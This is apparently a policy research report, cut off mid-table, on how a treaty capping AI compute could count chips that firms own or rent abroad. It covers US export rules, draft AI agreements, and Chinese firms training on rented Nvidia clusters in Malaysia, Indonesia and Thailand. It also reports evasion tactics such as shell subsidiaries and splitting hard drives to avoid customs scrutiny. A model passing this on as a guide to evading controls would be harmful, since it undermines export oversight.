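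The allocations covered only part of the compute in a country, although they look like a count by territory. BIS described each one as a limit on the installed base but planned to track it by adding up the exports it licensed from January 2025 on. Chips that had arrived earlier would not have counted. Small shipments apparently would not have counted either, since a separate exception let each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a license. Thirty buyers using that exception could have imported more in one year than their country's entire three-year allocation.

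Approved companies were a much bigger exception. Companies from nearly anywhere outside the embargoed group could apply for their own allowance in each country where they operated. That allowance rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. BIS intended it to stay about a year behind the clusters the most advanced models would require.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips imported by an approved company would not have counted against the host country's allocation. The same company's imports would have counted before it won approval, even if the chips went into the same building. One approved company's allowance for 2027 was more than six times the host's entire allocation, and several such companies could operate in one country. The country limits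 therefore mainly restricted buyers that BIS had not vetted. This fits the aim described by Carnegie Endowment (2025) of balancing control of a sensitive technology against the promotion of American exports.

Companies from the United States and the allied places could instead seek a worldwide approval, which set limits as shares of a company's AI compute rather than as amounts. They could place at most 25% of their AI compute outside the allied group and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. BIS calculated these shares from all the AI compute owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so this part of the rule counted compute by owner.

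In the invented example, suppose A is the United States and all its compute belongs to one approved company. The company's 25 foreign units are 20% of its 125 units, below the 25% limit. But if all 25 were in one country outside the allied group, they would far exceed the 7% limit, and the company would have to spread them over at least three countries. It could also install more abroad if it built more at home.

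The rule regulated users less strictly. Buyers in the allied places had to certify that they would not, without permission from BIS, rent companies from outside the group enough compute to train a closed model using 10^26 FLOP or more. Smaller rentals did not count toward any total for the customer's country. If a Malaysian company had imported chips under Malaysia's allocation and rented them to ByteDance, the chips would still have counted as Malaysian.

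BIS put the duty to apply for approval on the owner of the chips. If someone else operated them, the operator needed approval too.

Most of the rule never had any practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that it "has never been enforced." According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

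The diffusion rule is therefore good evidence of how officials would design a count, but no evidence of how companies would respond. The rule that replaced it applies the ultimate-parent test to a data center's customers, which brings American law closer to counting compute by user.

### What proposed AI agreements contain

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues largely avoids the counting problem, because its main provisions on chips and training set no national quotas. If Malaysia joined, a training run above the agreement's limit would be as illegal there as in China, whoever owned the chips.

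Each member would register every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents within its jurisdiction. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and the links between them. Members would have 120 days to compile it and would update it at least every 90 days after that. Before moving chips, even within one country, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

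Whether offshore compute counts depends largely on the meaning of "jurisdiction," which is not among the 20 terms the draft defines. Governments usually have jurisdiction over their territory, but they also have some over their companies abroad. If an American company had a cluster in a country outside the agreement, the United States might have to register it, but no one would if jurisdiction meant only territory. A cluster could also span two jurisdictions. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, even in different buildings, so chips in Johor and Singapore could form a single cluster.

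For countries that stay out, the draft relies mainly on denying them hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the use. Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as a possible further step. Under the draft, the United States and China could also jointly limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, to prevent stockpiling. This global limit is the closest the draft comes to a national quota.

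According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against outsiders, not enforce it themselves. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the agreement could work without every country, provided that its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This argument is strong for chips not yet made, because so few companies can make them, but weaker for existing chips. About 18% of the world's compute is already outside the United States and China, and a host country that refused to join would keep its share.

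Other proposals also focus on where chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight of them and finds that seven include a registry of chip locations. Only two would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Just one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, includes restrictions on cloud access by outsiders, and those are optional. The registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would record who owns each chip and where it is. Those records could be used to count chips by territory or by owner, but not by user.

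This emphasis makes sense if inspectors can monitor nearly every chip. A secondary account, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), describes a joint US–China system that would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites. With perfect tracking and a limit on each training run, nobody would need to know who owned which chips. But if 1.5% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 went untracked, that would be about 300,000 H100 equivalents, which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days if someone assembled them in one place.

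The problem of counting offshore compute arises again if governments want to limit total compute, for example to keep one side from building up a large reserve of permitted chips. It also arises if only the United States and China sign the agreement, because most offshore compute would then be in countries with no duty to declare it.

### Foreign forces under the adapted CFE treaty

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem with armies stationed abroad. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons of each Cold War bloc. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, the treaty's members negotiated an adapted version, signed in 1999, with two kinds of ceiling. A country's national ceiling limited the weapons its own forces held anywhere in the treaty area, and its territorial ceiling limited the ground weapons on its soil, including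 those of foreign forces. An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the American national ceiling and the German territorial one.

The same design would work fairly well for compute that firms own abroad. A's 25 foreign units would count toward A's national ceiling, so moving chips abroad would not free up allowance. They would also count toward the host states' territorial ceilings, which would prevent any one host from becoming a large reserve for others.

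The comparison with tanks fails for rented compute, because armies generally own the tanks they use and have to be where the tanks are. A national ceiling on tanks therefore limits both the tanks a country owns and the tanks it uses. If negotiators applied the same ceilings to compute, the 15 units that B's firms rent from third-country owners would count toward the ceilings of the owners' and hosts' countries but not toward B's. To include them in B's total, negotiators would have to add a third ceiling, on the compute each country uses.

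Distance also matters much less for chips than for weapons. Before the original treaty was signed, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, where they no longer counted but were farther from any front. A laboratory that moves its training to another country loses little as long as the chips stay together. The adapted treaty also let countries exceed their territorial ceilings for temporary deployments. A similar exception for compute would be more dangerous, because a few weeks of extra compute could be enough for a whole breakout.

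The negotiators had solved the counting problem on paper, but the adapted treaty never came into force. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, because NATO's members first wanted Russia to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised.

### Shipping fuel under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. Emissions from international shipping were hard to assign to a country, because a Greek company's ship might be registered in Panama, refuel in Singapore and carry Chinese goods to Germany. Negotiators considered eight ways to assign them, including to the country that sold the fuel, the ship operator's country or the cargo owner's country. These three options roughly correspond to counting compute by territory, owner or user.

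They could not agree on any of them. Governments report emissions from this fuel separately and do not count them toward any country's limit. The protocol left countries to pursue reductions through the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping.

A compute cap could easily end up the same way, with negotiators setting the disputed chips aside to finish the rest of the agreement. In the example, this would exclude 40 of the 180 units and give the same result as a count by territory.

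Offshore compute is easier to monitor than international shipping in one respect. A data center stays in one country, where inspectors can visit it, while ships burn fuel on the high seas. But exempting offshore compute from a cap would do far more damage than exempting shipping from a climate treaty. International shipping produces roughly 2% to 3% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, whereas chips abroad make up about a third of the compute that Chinese firms use. Climate damage also depends on total emissions, so leaving out a small share makes a treaty only slightly less effective. But a breakout can succeed with a single cluster, and a firm planning a breakout would put that cluster wherever chips did not count.

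## Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand

American export controls had a similar gap until November 2026. They restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy, but mostly not which they could rent. Chinese companies therefore rented Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia, trained models there and took the weights home. Journalists have documented three such arrangements since 2025, and a White House official has alleged a fourth. Only one of the four accounts includes a completed training run.

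### How an offshore training run works

The most complete account is *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report that follows an unnamed Chinese developer to a data center in Malaysia.

For an offshore run, a company from outside China buys and installs the servers. It often finds the customer first, because the chips are expensive and lose value quickly. Huang and Lin describe a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian site. One investor recalled the fund's managers urging him to move "before the rules tighten up." A Chinese customer can also take over chips meant for someone else, as when a Beijing firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had set aside for an American cloud company.

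The Chinese company then signs a lease, usually through a subsidiary. The developer in Huang and Lin's account had used the same data center since July 2024 through a company in Singapore. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using their chips, and the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. It rented about 300 servers.

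The training data also have to reach the chips. The developer's engineers spent more than eight weeks in China refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left the country. In early March 2025, four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. Sending that much over the internet could have taken months, which suggests a slow connection, since the transfer would take 74 days at 100 megabits per second but about a week at a gigabit per second. The engineers had packed all the drives together on an earlier trip, but this time they divided them among four suitcases to make Malaysian customs less suspicious.

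During the run, the operator supplies power, cooling and repairs, and the customer's engineers can control the training remotely. Training software normally saves a copy of the weights at intervals so that a breakdown doesn't ruin the run. The customer can also send these copies home, and would then lose only the most recent work if someone cut off its access.

Bringing the finished model back to China is easier than taking the training data out, because even a very large model is small compared with 80 terabytes of data. The engineers returned with several hundred gigabytes, including the model's weights. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Caijing. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a gigabit connection can transfer in about six hours.

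If each of the 300 servers held the usual eight chips, the developer had about 2,400 chips. Assuming they were H100s running at 40% utilization, they could have completed 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but 10^26 FLOP would have taken more than three years. The cluster was substantial for training a specialized model but far too small for training a frontier model.

### Why it was mostly lawful until November 2026

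BIS mainly controlled the physical movement of chips. Exports of Nvidia accelerators to Malaysia typically needed no BIS license, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. A Malaysian or Singaporean buyer also passed the ultimate-parent test, and no chips went to China if the buyer's Chinese customer only used them remotely.

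Caijing lists three ways Chinese companies could still break the law: renting controlled compute without permission while on an American blacklist, hiding their real owner behind a foreign shell company and lying to the provider, or secretly shipping the chips on to China.

The Malaysian case comes close to the second of these. The data center knew its customer and had asked for the Malaysian company, so the developer apparently did not deceive it. It is less clear whether Nvidia's auditors knew. Huang and Lin write that layers of intermediaries make it unclear whether anyone violated American rules. The Commerce Department had added to the uncertainty in May 2025 by warning American companies to take steps against customers using their chips to train Chinese models.

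Local law was no obstacle either. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry told reporters it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, but that AI servers were not controlled goods there and data centers could make their own commercial decisions, as AFP reported in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). China's foreign ministry replied that it required Chinese firms to obey local law and opposed pressure on other countries to restrict their cooperation with China.

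In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would treat remote access to a chip like an export, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since ended much of Chinese firms' freedom to rent chips abroad.

### INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta

In October 2025 the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison had 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers in place in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the Wall Street Journal investigation that traced the sale.

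Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer, and Indosat then bought the racks for about $100 million. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai joined the negotiations, though only INF Tech signed the contract. Qi Yuan, who founded INF Tech and heads Fudan's AI institute, is an American citizen. The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Washington blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over alleged work on supercomputers for the Chinese military.

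PC Gamer also reports that the chips ended up in China, but this seems to be a misreading. The Journal's subheading, which appears in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), places them in Indonesia, "ready to help" a group from Shanghai. The location matters because moving the chips to China without a license would have been smuggling, while export-control lawyers whom the Journal consulted said that using them in Jakarta was lawful.

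INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers are subject to the same regulation. Nvidia said its compliance team clears partners before they receive products, and criticized the Biden administration's controls for giving ground to foreign rivals.

INF Tech planned to train models for finance and scientific research, but none of these accounts mentions a finished model. At 40% utilization, 2,304 B200s would complete 10^24 FLOP in under six days, 10^25 in eight weeks and 10^26 in 18 months.

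### ByteDance's plan with Aolani

ByteDance's plan in Malaysia is much larger. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems there, containing roughly 36,000 B200s. The systems would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Tanna and Christy's summary of the story for Reuters. ByteDance wanted the chips for research and development outside China and for its customers worldwide. A cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days.

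Investors including K3 Ventures of Singapore founded Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. ByteDance has rented H100 servers from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025. In March 2026 Aolani valued its hardware at about $100 million, enough to buy around 3,200 H100s at $31,000 each. The planned expansion would multiply the value of its hardware about 25-fold. Tom's Hardware wrote that the first payments had reportedly gone through, but that it was unclear who was financing the expansion.

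It is uncertain how much of the ByteDance cluster Aolani has built since then. In September 2026, Aolani announced an agreement with Nvidia and said it expected to install 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of over 48,000 (Aolani, 2026). The other 26,000 or so, well short of the cluster's 36,000, may include part of it, but the announcement does not mention ByteDance or how many chips were already running.

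In October, Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, to start operating in the second half of 2027, compared with about 80 megawatts committed in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Letters of intent are usually not binding, and Aolani has little use for the capacity without chips. Nvidia's freeze on server deliveries to the region, which applies to Dell and Supermicro according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026), may delay even the 22,000 chips planned for early 2027.

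An Nvidia spokesperson defended the ByteDance arrangement, saying that the export rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" by design, and that winning these clouds' business would bring jobs and tens of billions of dollars to the United States. Nvidia also has a more direct interest in Aolani's success, because their September agreement includes revenue sharing and credit support. Aolani said that it follows all export controls and wants to serve many companies, and that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim to them. ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters.

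ByteDance was in talks about more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to The Decoder. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company has also used over 2,000 in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary. Benzinga relays a report that Tencent signed a three-year contract, with options to extend, for most of the first 15,000 Blackwell chips of Datasection, an Asian neocloud.

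### Moonshot, Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its performance surprised many people in Silicon Valley. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of violating American export rules. He wrote on X that Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300s and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan 2026, *White House*). The GB300 combines Nvidia's own CPUs with B300 accelerators, which succeeded the B200.

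In the quoted passage, Kratsios calls the training only likely, does not tie the Thai chips to K3, and does not give the number of chips or name an operator. Many retellings nevertheless say that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). China's foreign ministry objected the next day to politicizing technology and trade, but did not address the Thai chips in the remarks that Caijing quotes.

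Buying the servers without a license would clearly have been illegal, even through a foreign subsidiary, while renting chips that a Thai company owned would generally have been legal unless Moonshot hid its identity. The Commerce Department had confirmed in a May 2026 memo that its restrictions cover Chinese companies outside China. Nvidia had earlier denied that any loophole for such subsidiaries existed, according to 快科技's *Kimi K3太强惹麻烦！美国指控月之暗面违规用GB300芯片训练* (2026).

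Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, that is, trained K3 on Fable's answers. If he is right, some of K3's ability came from an American model, so K3's quality is weak evidence of how much compute Moonshot had.

Moonshot may also have rented Nvidia chips inside China. Bloomberg saw financing documents for an August 2026 deal covering 32 B300 servers in Qingyang, in western China. The price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), roughly 350% above the American rate (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a drone distributor.

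If the documents are accurate and each server holds eight chips, Moonshot agreed to pay about $253,000 to rent each chip. Indosat paid about $43,000 to buy each of its Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The chips and contract terms differ, but a price gap that large would explain why Chinese companies prefer to rent abroad.

### What was planned, installed and used

| Case | Planned | Installed | Used for training | Time for 10^26 FLOP at 40% |
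|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | Same as installed | About 300 servers (perhaps 2,400 chips) | Yes, engineers took the weights home in 2025 | 3.3 years, if H100s |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 B200s | All, by October 2025 | No finished model reported | 18 months |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Unknown; Aolani had about $100 million of hardware in March 2026 | No specific run reported | 36 days, if complete |
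| Moonshot, Thailand | Unknown | GB300s, number unknown | "Likely," according to Kratsios | Unknown |

The chips these accounts describe as installed add up to only about 11,000 H100 equivalents, excluding Moonshot's. ByteDance's full plan would raise the total to around 93,000. ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the compute Chinese firms rent remotely is about a million H100 equivalents. Either journalists have examined only a small part of the market closely, or that estimate is too high.

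Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) describes between 32% and 63% of Southeast Asia's data center capacity as linked to China. This doesn't establish how much capacity Chinese firms rent, because the range is very wide and a link to China could mean that a Chinese firm owns the data center rather than rents space in it.

### Training abroad, serving users at home

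Chinese firms that rent chips abroad usually train their models there and run them in China, an arrangement people in the Chinese industry call 外训内推, or "train outside, infer inside." They do this because China has plenty of low-end and mid-range compute but too few of the high-end chips that very large training runs need, according to experts who spoke to Caijing. Serving users doesn't require such large clusters, because separate small groups of chips can handle different customers.

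The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their main models, Qwen and Doubao, at least partly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Chinese companies increasingly run the finished models at home on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. Data center operators in Singapore told the newspaper that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China.

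The division between training abroad and serving users from China is not complete. Private data may not leave China, so companies must train on Chinese users' data at home. DeepSeek also does its main training in China, using Nvidia chips that it stockpiled before the American ban and, according to a report in The Information relayed by The Decoder, thousands of smuggled Blackwells. ByteDance plans to use the Malaysian cluster partly to serve customers outside China.

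A firm with enough compute to train a model may still not have enough to serve its users. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's release because demand strained its capacity. A government that wanted a forbidden model for its own research or military would have far fewer users to serve, though heavy automated research could still need a lot of compute.

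Chinese cloud companies are also building their own data centers abroad. Alibaba opened its sixth data center in Malaysia in November 2026, and the headline of ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) describes the company as betting on replacements for foreign AI chips. Beijing could give orders to Alibaba far more easily than to Aolani, but Alibaba's sites would add less to a breakout if they relied on weaker Chinese chips.

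### What the rented chips would add to a Chinese breakout

The rented chips' main advantage is quality. The United States bars Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China, and the best chip it has been willing to allow there is the H200. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, if completed, would match the peak speed of about 82,000 H200s. This advantage could shrink quickly, as The Decoder reports that Beijing approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in January 2026. If Chinese companies received that many and could connect them, Beijing would have direct control over nearly five times the Malaysian cluster's peak compute.

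A company that already rents the chips for training would need to prepare little besides the data. The developer in Malaysia took more than eight weeks to prepare its data, but engineers can do that work in China before anyone abroad sees anything unusual. Foreign governments might then have only the 36 days of the training run to notice.

Detecting a forbidden training run depends heavily on the data center's operator. Its staff can see how much power the cluster draws and how long the chips have been busy, and they know who pays the bills. But they cannot easily tell a forbidden run from a permitted one, and they have little reason to ask. The Malaysian data center that proposed a new shell company was helping its customer avoid scrutiny. Aolani would risk much of its business if it reported ByteDance. Inspectors could not count on operators to volunteer their records, so a compute cap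 would need to give inspectors their own access to them.

Kratsios's post suggests that Washington can learn about offshore training in other ways. But he posted it about a week after K3's release. If he had no earlier warning, he learned of the training too late to stop it, though the government may have known for months and kept quiet.

A Chinese company using these chips would still depend on the host state's consent and power supply, the operator's staff and Nvidia's spare parts. Thailand has already asked operators to pause 49 construction projects while it drafts new laws, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts*. But a delivery freeze would not affect chips that are already running, and a shortage of spare parts would hardly affect a 36-day run, so only the host state or the operator could stop such a run in time.

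Rented chips in Southeast Asia would help China most in a secret breakout that ran on a cluster a Chinese company had already leased and used for ordinary training. They would be much less reliable if China left the agreement openly, because the United States would then know where to look and could press Malaysia or Thailand to shut the cluster down before the training run finished.

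## Megaspeed and Nscale: identifying who really uses a data center

A company could probably use offshore compute for a forbidden training run without other governments learning of it in time. Satellites can find a large data center and power records can show that it is busy, but neither reveals who rents the chips or what the chips compute. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and nobody has yet publicly accounted for all of that hardware. Nscale, a British neocloud, earned most of its 2025 revenue from a ByteDance-owned customer whose name did not reveal the connection.

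### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. It quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington had blacklisted. Megaspeed's ownership is hard to trace. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, could not locate the Singaporean behind the company. The address of an investment firm he owns was a co-working space, where a receptionist found no record of the firm.

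Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to calculate that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 accelerators, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 accelerators, about 50,000 fewer than the import total, according to the Bloomberg passages quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

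The gap seems to consist mostly of Nvidia's best chips. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them in the data centers, according to a summary of the Bloomberg story by Crypto News Navigator. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the chips in storage accounted for the gap.

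Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100 equivalents. If someone connected them in one place, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 26 days at 40% utilization. But the chips may have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and customs records are an imperfect way to count chips. Epoch AI does not rule out in its model that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

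### What investigators have established and what they allege

The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore's police have confirmed their own investigation into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws," according to CryptoRank's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*.

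Megaspeed apparently still received chips after Nvidia refused to sell to it. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary, another batch of Blackwells arrived around November 2025, five months after Nvidia listed the company. Megaspeed may have ordered them earlier or bought them from a reseller. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and other partners. Nvidia's own list therefore covers only part of the market.

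*Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (Free Malaysia Today, April 2026) reported that Bridge Data Centres had replaced Megaspeed at its Malaysian facility with another cloud provider, Zenlayer. A satellite image would not have shown the change of tenant.

On December 8, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed new charges in a case they began in March against people linked to the American server maker Supermicro. They now allege that a Chinese executive financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). The prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that the conspirators deceived American inspectors about servers that had already left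 for China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

The Associated Press called this the Trump administration's "most definitive allegation to date" against Megaspeed in *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), a story carried by Broadband Breakfast. It remains an allegation, since one defendant is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) does not name Megaspeed as a defendant.

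The new charges also complicate estimates of smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch AI treated the Supermicro case and Megaspeed's missing chips as separate, because the unnamed buyer in the March indictment appeared to be a different company. The two cases make up almost 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of publicly alleged diversions. If some chips are included in both cases, the total counts them twice.

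Press reports give larger but less certain figures. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed arranged nearly $12 billion of orders for Chinese companies, more than twice the value of its known imports. That figure counts orders rather than deliveries, and Megaspeed may have arranged purchases for others without ever owning the chips.

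Whether officials pursued the case properly is also in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report making that claim. The joint statement instead describes a handover to the Justice Department. House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department for its records, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

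The case influenced policy mainly by drawing attention. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Four days later, BIS announced the remote-access rule, which the Commerce Department had reportedly delayed for a year. Nvidia's board has since reinstated Huang, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

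Most of the public argument concerns chips that may have gone to China. Much less is known about who used the tens of thousands that stayed in Southeast Asia, although these would matter just as much in a breakout. A breakout could also be over in weeks, and the investigation has moved much more slowly than that. The inspection in Singapore came at least five months after the investigation opened, and the first charges that mention Megaspeed came after about two years.

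### Nscale and its customer Spring

Nscale is developing data centers in Norway, Britain, Portugal and Texas, and expects its revenue to rise from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $30 billion in 2027 if a planned deal goes through, according to The Information.

In 2025 Nscale earned 73% of its revenue from Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that used more than 2,000 of Nscale's B200s in Norway. Morales reports that Nscale's filings for a share listing in the United States did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. The contract helped Nscale win deals worth billions of dollars with Microsoft and Anthropic, two of ByteDance's American competitors.

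This does not show that Nscale or ByteDance broke any law. Renting chips to Chinese companies was mostly legal in 2025, and a share prospectus is meant to list risks such as reliance on one customer. Nscale may well have known who owned Spring, but anyone without access to its records would have seen only a building in Norway, a British operator and perhaps a Singaporean customer. None of these suggests Chinese ownership, yet the ultimate-parent test would count Spring as Chinese.

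At 40% utilization, 2,000 B200s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 6.5 days and 10^26 in 21 months. Spring's cluster could therefore have broken the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues within a week, but it was too small to train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. It would draw about 7 megawatts, far too little to appear in Epoch AI's database of large data centers.

### What C4ADS found in public records

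C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, examined how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. It combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data, and described three pathways:

| Pathway | Period | What C4ADS counted |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions | July 2025–January 2026 | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million |
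| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 2023–2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million |
| Companies with opaque ownership, such as Megaspeed | 2022–2025 | $4.6 billion of imports by Megaspeed |

The evidence for the university purchases comes from procurement contracts, which often list chips among many other products. C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that one state-owned research institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. The United States has restricted exports of the A100 to China since 2022. Such purchases continue, and AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes one from October 2026.

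At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would have contained around 440 chips. Adding the 56 gives roughly 500, about a thousandth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it searched only about six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. The comparison suggests that public records show very little of the trade, unless Epoch AI's estimate is far too high.

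The $4.6 billion Megaspeed figure covers everything the company is known to have imported, including chips that Nvidia later found in place. C4ADS does not count that sum as diverted, and claims only that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Even perfect trade records would show only how many chips Malaysia has, not who uses them, because they record goods that cross a border and a rental moves no goods. A server in Johor has the same customs entry whether its owner rents it to a Malaysian bank or to ByteDance, and no new entry appears if the customer changes.

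### What would reveal the user or the workload

Inspectors under a compute cap would want to know where the chips are, who uses them and whether a training run breaks the cap. They cannot learn all three from a single method.

| Method | Where are Megaspeed's missing chips? | Who is behind Nscale's customer? | Does a run break the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identity checks | No | Yes | No |
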